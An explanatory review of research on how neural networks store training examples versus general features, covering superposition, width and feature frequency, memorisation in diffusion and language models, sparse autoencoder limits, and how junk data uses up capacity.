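Suppose a network uses a polygon to store six examples, no two of which share an active feature. About 99 per cent of pairs of examples meet this condition. The six arrows, each of length √2, point to the corners of a hexagon. To rebuild an example, the network takes the dot product of its arrow with each of the six arrows. The result is 2 for the example itself, 1 for its two neighbours, and −1 or −2 for the other three. The offsets subtract 1, and ReLU sets anything negative to 0. That leaves 1 for the correct example and 0 for the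 rest, so the network reproduces the example perfectly.

In principle this works for any number of non-overlapping examples, but the corners get closer together as examples are added, so the arrows have to be longer to keep them apart. A hundred examples need arrows about 22.5 long. Weight decay works against longer arrows by keeping the parameters small. In the trained networks the arrows were longest at around 30 examples, so networks with more examples than that must have reproduced them imperfectly.

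With many examples, the network instead mostly represented just five of the 10,000 features, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Most examples contain at most one of the five. We can call a direction that represents one training example an example feature, and a direction that represents a property shared by many examples a general feature.

The general solution does only slightly better on new data. Five features account for about 0.05 per cent of the squared length of an average example, so even a perfect pentagon captures almost none of it. The toy network shows how the two kinds of storage differ in shape, but gives little evidence of how well a useful model would generalise.

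### Measuring how much room an example gets

To follow the change from one arrangement to the other, Henighan and colleagues calculated the dimensionality of each example, which is the share of the hidden space that it has to itself:

D_i = |h_i|² ÷ Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

The numerator is the squared length of example i's arrow. The denominator is the sum of the squared distances that all the examples' arrows, including i's own, extend along ĥ_i, the arrow of length 1 that points in i's direction. An example that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1.

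In the hexagon, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6, so each example has a dimensionality of 2/6, or a third. The general rule follows from symmetry. If T arrows of squared length r² are spread evenly over m dimensions, their total squared length, T × r², divides equally among the dimensions, giving T × r²/m in each direction. Dividing r² by this gives a dimensionality of m/T, which is each example's equal share of the m dimensions.

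The same formula works for features if the columns of W replace the arrows. With small training sets, the examples' dimensionality followed m/T and the features' was close to zero. With large ones, five features had high dimensionality, though noticeably below the 2/5 expected of a perfect pentagon, because the small contributions of the other 9,995 features add up.

At intermediate dataset sizes, neither examples nor features had much room, and the geometry was messy. Average test loss peaked in this range, so the network showed double descent as the dataset grew. The data contained no errors, and Henighan's group attributes the peak to the compression itself, because two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features without losing some of each example. In networks with four hidden dimensions, strong weight decay removed the peak and longer training made it larger.

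### What sets the switch to general features

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their replies with it. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, rebuilt the two-dimensional experiment and found the same three stages at different dataset sizes.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon of examples breaks down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
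| General features appear | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

A network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. At their peak loss, the original networks were only slightly worse than that, while some of Jermyn's were much worse. Neither side could explain the difference. The evidence therefore supports the pattern well, but not the exact thresholds.

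Jermyn also tested two explanations for the switch. The first is that the network runs out of room for examples. In that case, stronger weight decay, which limits the length of the arrows, should make the switch happen with fewer examples, but changing the weight decay did not affect when it happened. The second is that a network can separate a feature from its surroundings only after the feature has appeared several times in different combinations. When Jermyn varied how often features occurred, the networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. At the original frequency of one in 1,000, that takes about 10,000 examples, which is between the two thresholds in the table.

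This counts against the idea that networks generalise only when they run out of capacity, at least in this setting. But with more than two hidden dimensions, the results for different frequencies did not match as closely, so the number of appearances is probably not the only factor.

Marius Hobbhahn's *More findings on memorization and double descent* varied the design more widely. With 1,000 features, each ten times as frequent as before, the switch came ten times earlier. The ten-appearances rule predicts this, although Hobbhahn changed the number and the frequency of the features together. The same stages appeared in a network with a ReLU between its layers and in one trained with the type of loss that language models use. In the simplest cases, Hobbhahn could read the stored examples directly from the parameters, but could not decode them in slightly more complicated networks.

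It is debatable whether the polygon is a failure to generalise. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that when there are fewer examples than features, treating each example as a unit explains the data equally well and more simply. Nothing in the network's training shows that the experimenter generated the data from 10,000 separate features. Chris Olah, a co-author, replied that only the general solution did better than chance on new data, but he accepted that the objection has some merit and that the answer depends on what natural data are like.

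### When repeated examples displace general features

Real training sets contain some items many times, so Jermyn also repeated some examples in large training sets. Two or three copies made no difference. In a set of 30,000, an example with five copies took one of the five places in the pentagon, and the network learned only four general features. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features.

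A rough calculation suggests how many copies this takes. Suppose there are T training examples and n features, each active with probability q. Learning one general feature helps on the T × q examples that contain it. Memorising an example with R copies helps with about n × q features in each copy, or R × n × q in total. The two benefits are equal when R = T/n. Because q cancels out, it should not matter how rare the features are.

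The networks' actual threshold was lower when T was large relative to n:

R ≈ 0.4 × T/n

With 100,000 examples and 10,000 features, the formula gives about 4 copies. Each feature then appears about 100 times, so a few copies of one example can outweigh a feature that appears 25 times as often. On smaller datasets, the networks needed more copies than the formula gives, which is only 1.2 for the set of 30,000. The results were also noisy, and Jermyn used a rough criterion for memorisation, counting an example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1 per cent.

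Under this rule, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Real text is unlikely to follow the formula exactly, because a larger corpus also adds new features, while n is fixed in the toy model.

### Stored examples in image networks

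Researchers have reproduced the toy-model result in other small networks and found something similar in image generators. No one has demonstrated anything comparable in language models, where memorised text appears to be spread across the network and mixed with general ability.

Olah made the first attempt on real data, with a network that classifies handwritten digits using 512 hidden units. For each training image, Olah looked for the direction in which that image stood out most from the others. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. These tended to be strange-looking digits, and Olah suggested the network might have memorised them.

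Hobbhahn reproduced this too, but Hobbhahn's *More findings on maximal data dimension* reports that the scores had almost the same distribution before training as after it, and ranked the images in much the same order. An untrained network has memorised nothing, so the measure seems mainly to detect unusual images, whether or not the network treats them as special cases.

Better evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a two-layer network that removes noise from images. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are sufficiently distinct, training can settle into a solution that stores a scaled copy of each image in the parameters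 of its own unit. With far more images than units, the parameters can instead capture the main ways images vary within groups of similar images.

Their experiments matched the theory. A network trained on five photographs of faces stored recognisable copies of them in its parameters, while one trained on 10,000 stored general facial patterns. When some images were duplicated many times, the network stored those individually and learned general patterns from the rest, much as in Jermyn's experiment. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise notes that real diffusion models often produce a mixture of copied and new images, although several theories predict that the whole model switches from copying to producing new images at once.

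The theory also predicts that a memorised image will strongly activate a few units, while a new image will moderately activate many. Zhang, Li and colleagues used this difference to detect memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator. Their method achieved an AUC of 0.987, where 1 is perfect, on 500 memorised and 500 new images.

This supports the distinction between example features and general features, but it does not support the polygon, because each image has its own unit in the two-layer theory, while the examples share two dimensions in the toy model. A strong response in a few units of Stable Diffusion also does not prove that those units store the image.

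*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2024) reported that individual neurons were responsible for particular memorised images. When the researchers disabled those neurons, the model stopped reproducing the images. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, later showed that this had not erased the images. The original captions no longer produced them, but other inputs did. Different inputs for the same image also produced very different activations, and the methods for locating memorised content identified different sets of parameters depending on the input.

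The two sets of findings may be compatible. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations at the first step of generation, when the image is almost pure noise, while Zhang and Li's group measured them near the end. Many different early activations could lead to the same distinctive state later.

### Memorised passages in language models

In the same LessWrong discussion, Olah suggested that an example feature in a language model might be a direction that activates only when the preceding tokens match a particular passage, and that predicts the passage's next token. Such features would be hard to confirm. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody knows the true features of a trained network, and the tools for estimating them can score well on standard tests even when their directions have barely moved from random starting values.

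Most researchers have therefore looked for the parameters involved in recitation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied the Pythia models, whose developers published their training data and many versions saved during training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They took 32 memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data, 32 with five or fewer, and two comparison groups of passages not memorised.

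At each saved version of the model, Eichin's group simulated a training step that included the passage. They then measured how closely the resulting parameter change matched the direction that would most reduce the model's loss on that passage. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the score was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the much-copied passages, about 0.25 for the rare ones and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise.

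The parameters involved in memorisation were spread through the model but concentrated in the layers nearest the input, and in feed-forward layers more than attention layers. Training on other text tended to overwrite the much-copied passages, so the model needed further copies to restore them. This training had little effect on the rare passages, which were stored in directions that other text seldom changed. Overwriting was weaker in larger models, which helps to explain why they need fewer copies.

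Eichin and colleagues stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reciting the memorised passages by setting its most influential parameters, fewer than one in 10,000, to zero. The loss on the unmemorised passages rose only slightly. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) had the same effect.

That head is more likely to be a component that all the passages depend on than the place where they are stored. Eichin's group suggests that the models develop a shared mechanism for recitation early in training. Such a mechanism is close to the opposite of an example feature, because it serves many passages at once. The researchers caution that they did not establish how the intervention affects the model's other abilities.

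Other studies have linked recitation to quite different layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites one that linked it to an attention head in the lower layers and another that reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. These results do not have to conflict, because reciting a passage takes many steps and breaking any of them can stop it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that some circuits could start a recitation and keep it going, while others could only keep it going.

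The type of text also affects how easily memorized examples can be removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 items repeated 128 times. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they included strings of random tokens. The researchers then tried two methods of finding and disabling the neurons responsible for the repeated items. One of the two methods removed the random strings with little damage to the model. The repeated stories were harder to remove, and removing them harmed the model's predictions on new stories more.

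The random strings are much more like the examples in the toy model, which rarely share a feature. A story, by contrast, shares its vocabulary, grammar and plot with thousands of others, so a network can store it as a few adjustments to what it has already learned. Ghosal and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that ordinary training does not arrive at a solution that keeps stored examples separate from general knowledge.

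In one study, language models kept much of their memorised text in separate neurons, but they had to be trained specifically to do so. The models had a reserve of neurons, and each repeated text switched on its own fixed selection of them, so that training on other texts did not overwrite what those neurons stored. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the reserve removed more than half of the models' advantage in predicting repeated texts over new ones, while predictions on new text remained as good as with ordinary training.

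## Which concepts does a network of a given size represent?

With plenty of data, Henighan and colleagues' toy network, which had two hidden dimensions, learned general features, but only five of the 10,000 in its data. A network with more hidden dimensions can represent more features, and the number depends on how much overlap between them it can tolerate. Which features it learns depends mainly on how often each occurs and how much each improves the network's predictions.

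### How width limits overlap

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. If a network represents v features in m dimensions and v is larger than m, the largest overlap is at least the following, however well the network arranges them:

√((v − m) ÷ (m(v − 1)))

For three features in a plane, this gives 0.5, the overlap between arrows 120 degrees apart. For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it gives 0.031. Errors usually count by their square, which here is about 0.001, or 1/m. Doubling the width to 2,000 dimensions lowers the squared overlap to about 0.0005. So when there are many more features than dimensions, doubling the width halves the interference, and the exact number of features hardly matters.

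In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have the same small overlap, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 dimensions. If a network represents more features than that, some pairs have to overlap more than others.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how overlap affects the loss. Their toy network was similar to Henighan and colleagues', but some features occurred more often than others. They also generated new examples at every training step, so the network could not lower its loss by memorising a fixed dataset.

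With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, largely the most frequent ones. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, the network showed strong superposition, representing nearly all the features with overlapping vectors.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores, so it depends on how common those features are. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.2, where the most common feature has rank 1, the theory predicts that doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 per cent. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and doubling the width roughly halves it for a wide range of frequency patterns. Networks of the same width had a lower loss under strong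 superposition.

Under strong superposition, the most frequent features still had longer arrows and smaller overlaps than rarer ones. A rare concept may therefore be present in the network but harder to read accurately.

### Overlap in language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the language-model head, the final grid of parameters, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with this formula:

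loss = C/m^a + a part that does not depend on model size

The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts, so doubling the width cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by 47 per cent. If tokens were the features, weak superposition would predict much slower improvement, because token frequency falls roughly as 1/rank.

Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the balance between model size and data, grew as about the 2.5th power of width. Doubling the width therefore took nearly six times as many parameters.

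The matching exponent does not prove that interference causes the loss. Shi and colleagues note in their survey of superposition that the study treated tokens as the features and measured only the head, not the intermediate layers, where a model would represent more abstract concepts. They recommend testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

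Other mechanisms can produce an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues cite a theory in which many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, so averaging makes the loss inversely proportional to width. They argue that the theory applies mainly to overparameterised networks. They acknowledge that wider models are usually deeper, and that their toy network omits the transformer layers that process the text. The measurements are good evidence that language models pack token directions closely together, but much weaker evidence that this packing explains all of the improvement with size.

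### When a network leaves features out

Width, as well as weight decay, affects whether a network represents all its features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active in each example. Narrow networks represented some features and left the others with vectors of almost zero length, even though no feature was more useful than any other. Wider networks represented more features, and networks above a critical width represented all 10,000.

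This follows from a trade-off. Ignoring a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss. Representing it adds interference instead, which decreases with width but increases with the number of features active at the same time. For n features, with an average of E active in each example, the critical width is proportional to:

E × ln(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this comes to about 265, multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the strength of active features varies. Doubling the number of active features to 100 increases the critical width by about 70 per cent, while doubling the total number of features, with 50 still active, increases it by only 13 per cent. The width a network needs therefore depends much more on how many concepts occur together than on how many there are in total.

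Even the networks that ignored some features represented more features than they had dimensions, so a network can leave out some features and superpose the rest. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, networks tended to represent the common ones first and had to be wider to represent all the features.

### Ranking features by utility

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact rule for which features a toy network keeps. The network learns several tasks at once. It compresses each input into N numbers that all the tasks share, and each task has its own parameters for computing an answer from those numbers. A feature here is a direction in the input that a task needs, and its strength is how much of the task's answer depends on it. No two tasks need the same feature.

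They define the utility of a feature as:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A linear network provably reaches its lowest loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. Unlike the networks with a ReLU, it cannot filter out interference, so it represents at most one feature per dimension. The rule therefore describes which features a network keeps when it cannot use superposition.

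Suppose a common task makes up 92 per cent of the examples and a rare one 8 per cent, and each has four features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058, and the rare task's have utilities of 0.08, 0.02, 0.009 and 0.005. The table shows which feature the network adds at each width and how much error remains on each task, as a share of its error with no features.

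| Width | Feature added | Utility | Error left on common task | Error left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.92 | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.23 | 12% | 100% |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.102 | 4% | 100% |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.08 | 4% | 30% |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.058 | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.02 | 0% | 12% |

The rare task first gets a feature at width 4. A network of width 3 could learn the rare task almost perfectly if it trained on nothing else, but in this mixture it does better by using all three dimensions for the common task. More data with the same mixture does not change the ranking, but changing the mixture can. The rare task gets its first feature at width 3 if it makes up more than 10 per cent of the examples, and at width 2 if it makes up more than 20 per cent.

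Complex tasks, like rare ones, are at a disadvantage because their features have low utility. A complex task depends on many features of similar strength, so each one accounts for only a small part of the answer. In experiments that varied both frequency and complexity, utility predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone did not.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the rule with 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In one version, each task had a single feature, so the theory predicts that a network needs width 5 to learn the fifth most common task, width 6 to learn the sixth, and so on. The trained networks matched this prediction as closely as the tested widths allowed. In the main experiment, training for up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further, which suggests that the narrow networks were not simply learning more slowly.

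They argue that the usual scaling laws for language models imply a similar limit. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many models, and the common form for N parameters and D training tokens is:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α unchanged. For example, if the two terms were equal for a large model and α were 0.35, the value Liu and colleagues quote for the Chinchilla models, a smaller model with unlimited data would need at least a seventh as many parameters to match the large model's error. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold for extreme amounts of data.

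### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule describes the outcome of training, but not how a network reaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that narrow networks learn something about a rare task each time an example of it appears, but training on common tasks erases what they learned before the next example.

The simplest case has one shared dimension and two tasks that need perpendicular directions. Suppose the dimension lies close to the common task's direction. An example of the rare task turns it slightly towards the rare direction, and each later example of the common task turns it back. If the learning rate (the size of each training step) is η, the share of the turn that remains after G common examples is approximately:

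e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01, a gap of 100 common examples leaves the network with only about 13 per cent of what it had learned, so it starts almost from the beginning on the next rare example.

A wider network is less affected because it has enough dimensions to learn the common tasks well. Once the error on those tasks is small, they change the parameters only slightly, which leaves the other dimensions free for rare tasks. As in the utility rule, the network keeps a rare feature only if that feature's utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature it would otherwise keep.

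To separate forgetting from a lack of examples, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented the missing examples in one batch, keeping the total number of rare examples the same for every gap. Narrow networks improved after each batch but lost nearly all of the improvement before the next. Wide networks kept more of it and gradually learned the task. Longer gaps made learning worse at every width, but far more so in narrow networks. A large model therefore needs to retain only part of what it learns from each example, and what it retains can later contribute to a general rule. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues connect this to Feldman's argument that memorising rare cases can be useful.

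### Rare tasks in real text

The same researchers then trained five language models with the OLMo design on Dolma, a public text corpus, into which they inserted artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. The models are labelled as having 4 million to 4 billion parameters, though their full counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion. Training used up to 210 billion tokens.

For each task, the researchers chose 100 ordinary tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the *comparison* task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the *addition* task, the third token stands for the sum modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them.

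The frequency of the inserted tasks ranged from about one example every ten batches to about 1,000 per batch. At the lowest frequency, a full run of 50,000 batches includes about 5,000 examples, so each training pair appears roughly once.

Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks than smaller models. They improved on the unseen pairs as well as on the training pairs, so they had not merely memorised more. On the addition task, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task was frequent enough. The model's loss on the task was higher when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, although the total number was the same.

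**Features.** A model can solve the comparison task by placing the 100 tokens in order along a single direction. The researchers found such a direction in the first layer of a model that had learned the task. When they replaced a token's position along it with another token's, the model gave the answer appropriate to the new position 96 per cent of the time, which shows that it used this feature to make its predictions. For addition, they looked for the wave-like patterns that small networks use in modular arithmetic. Larger models and models that encountered the tasks more often developed the features for both tasks faster. The presence of the features correlated strongly with accuracy on unseen pairs.

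A gradient is the direction in which a batch of examples changes the parameters. The researchers selected the neurons most involved in the comparison task and compared each batch's gradient with the direction that would most improve performance on the task. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, this time keeping the cosine's sign.

On batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch, even on batches containing the task. On ordinary text alone, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task's neurons much more in the small model.

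The gradient measurements show interference, but they alone do not show that ordinary text erased the task. The average of 0.10 is positive, so the disturbance was not consistently in the harmful direction. The loss on the inserted task is better evidence of forgetting, and it shows that larger models kept more of their improvement when 100 batches separated the examples.

All the models trained on the same text in the same order, so they had very different ratios of data to size. In the longest runs, the smallest model received about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest received about 45. The extra data per parameter did not make up for the smallest model's limited capacity on rare tasks.

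The experiment does not rule out that large models may also represent more complicated functions or learn more from each example, and Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues describe these explanations as complementary to theirs. Their language-model experiments varied only the frequency of tasks, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They did not test larger models. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. Both inserted tasks also have exact rules, unlike much of what a language model learns.

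Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach a model a particular ability than making the model larger. This fits the worked example, where changing the mixture allowed a narrower network to learn the rare task.

### Skills as indivisible units

The idea that networks learn skills in order of frequency is older than these experiments. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, and a network either has it or does not. The k-th most frequently useful quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(a+1).

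In this theory, either model size or data can limit how many quanta a network learns:

limit from model size: n = N/C

limit from data: n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(a+1))

N is the number of parameters in the network, and C is the number of parameters each quantum uses. D is the number of training examples, and τ is the number of relevant examples needed to learn a quantum. With a = 0.4, doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta a network can hold, while doubling the data multiplies the number it can learn by only 1.64, because each new quantum is rarer than the last.

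As an invented example of how the two limits interact, suppose that a = 0.4, that each quantum takes 1,000 parameters and 1,000 relevant examples to learn, and that there are a billion training examples. The data are then enough to learn about 8,600 quanta, which take 8.6 million parameters. A smaller network would lack the rarest of these quanta, while a larger one would have spare parameters but too few examples to learn anything rarer. The utility rule covers only the limit from model size, because it assumes unlimited data.

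Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 small puzzles, some much more frequent than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and the input indicated which puzzle to solve. With more parameters or training examples, networks learned more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because this happened at different network or dataset sizes for different puzzles.

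The theory fits language models less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but for most it fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that predicting such a token depends on several quanta, each of which helps a little. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because we would also expect gradual improvement if larger models represented the same features with less interference.

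*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. The theory may therefore predict which skills are learned first more reliably than how long they take to learn.

The theories disagree mainly about what a small model lacks. Under the quantisation model, a small model lacks rare skills completely, while under the utility rule it may have some features of a task but not others. Under strong superposition, it has nearly all the features but reads the rare ones less accurately. All three theories predict that larger models do better on rare material, so higher scores alone cannot show which theory is right.

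### What sparse autoencoders can find

The most direct test would be to list the features inside models of different sizes. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each of the first network's activations from a few directions in a large set called a dictionary. Researchers then look at the text that activates each direction and try to name the concept it represents.

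Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders' dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. Many directions in the larger dictionaries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active directions in the largest.

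They then checked whether the dictionaries contained particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts mentioned often in the training text usually had a direction, while rare ones often did not. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working directions. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working directions to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

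These results mostly reflect the limits of the tool, and don't show that the network represents only frequent concepts. All three dictionaries came from the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but the larger ones included rarer concepts. Even the largest had directions for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked.

A sparse autoencoder, like the networks it is used to examine, has a limited number of directions and learns from data in which some concepts are rare. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training signal for an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. The paper tests this on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using a sparse autoencoder with the same number of directions. If the autoencoder misses a rare feature in this test,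 the cause is its training rather than a lack of directions.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for features in a model that had processed photographs of birds. It found no direction for purple underparts and attributed this to how few photographs show them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders that give rare concepts more weight, because ordinary ones represent them poorly.

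Frequency in the model's own training data may matter too, but Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they trained the sparse autoencoders on very similar text. The number of directions also depends on how finely a dictionary divides a concept. A single direction for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two directions in the next and eleven in the largest. A concept without its own direction may still be present as a combination of other directions. For example, a model could represent New York City with one direction for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State.

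### Searching for a known relation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a concept in advance and testing whether the model uses a particular representation of it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for factual relations, such as a country's capital, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear formula that converts the model's representation of the subject (France) into its representation of the answer (Paris). They then used the formula to edit the subject's representation and checked whether the model gave the intended new answer.

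The edits almost always worked if the subjects and answers in a relation appeared together often enough in the training data. On average, this took about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held early in training as well as at the end. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many appearances as the larger one, which agrees with the experiments on inserted tasks. But Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size, and GPT-J had different training data.

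The link with frequency was strong enough that a statistical model fitted only to OLMo could estimate how often the answers appeared in GPT-J's training data, based on how well the linear formulas worked in GPT-J. About 65 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true number, compared with 42 per cent when it used only the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the answers.

This method can also miss facts that a model has learned. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the edits worked for only 44 per cent of stars. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model had evidently learned many of these rare facts but did not represent the relation in a form that one linear formula could capture.

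## How does poor data use up a network's capacity?

Text that contains nothing worth learning still changes a network's parameters, and can erase useful facts that the network has only partly learned. Text with patterns of its own competes with those facts for capacity. A network can also memorise text that is repeated too often, at the expense of general skills.

### Junk biographies

To measure the harm done by worthless text, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on a mixture of useful and junk biographies, all invented. One token in eight came from the useful set, in which each fact appeared at least 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people. With 200,000 people in the useful set, each seen 100 times, a network trains on 20 million useful biographies and 140 million junk ones. Each junk person therefore appears 1.4 times on average, which is far too few for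 the network to memorise the junk. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out the seven-to-one ratio of junk to useful text.)

After 100 exposures, networks stored 20 times less useful knowledge with junk than the 1 bit per parameter they stored without it. Longer training recovered most of the loss:

| Exposures of each useful fact, with junk | Reduction compared with 100 exposures and no junk | Approximate bits per parameter |
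|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 0.05 |
| 300 | 3-fold | 0.33 |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | 0.77 |

The recovery in the last row was less complete than it looks. Networks trained on useful facts alone reach 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so at equal exposures the junk still cut useful storage by a factor of about 2.6. The 1,000-exposure run with junk also took 80 times as long as a 100-exposure run without it.

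Junk biographies of only 1,000 people, shown repeatedly, did no harm. A network can store the details of 1,000 people in roughly 50,000 bits, and after that, further copies barely change its parameters. This suggests that the damage in the main experiment came from the constant supply of new, arbitrary details. Each junk biography pushed the parameters towards facts that would hardly ever come up again, which disturbed the useful facts already stored.

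Allen-Zhu and Li then added the same special token to the start of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, this reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, the networks stored as much as networks trained without junk did after 100. Nothing in the training data explained the token. The useful and junk biographies used the same sentence templates, so the token was probably the only early sign that a biography's details would appear again.

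### Source tags on web text

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could serve as tags in real training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) by putting each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the tags out for the last 10 per cent of training so the model would also work without them.

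A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. Scrambled addresses worked too, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source rather than from what the names mean.

This is weaker evidence about capacity than the biography experiment. The tagged model was no better at predicting new text than the ordinary one, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how many facts it stored. They also ran each experiment only once.

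*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed tags speed up training but coarse ones make no noticeable difference. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags did worse on short prompts because they were less able to infer the hidden context on their own.

### A threshold for learning facts

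Most real training text falls between useful facts and pure junk. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They varied the share of training tokens that came from the biographies, called the mixing ratio, and tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer.

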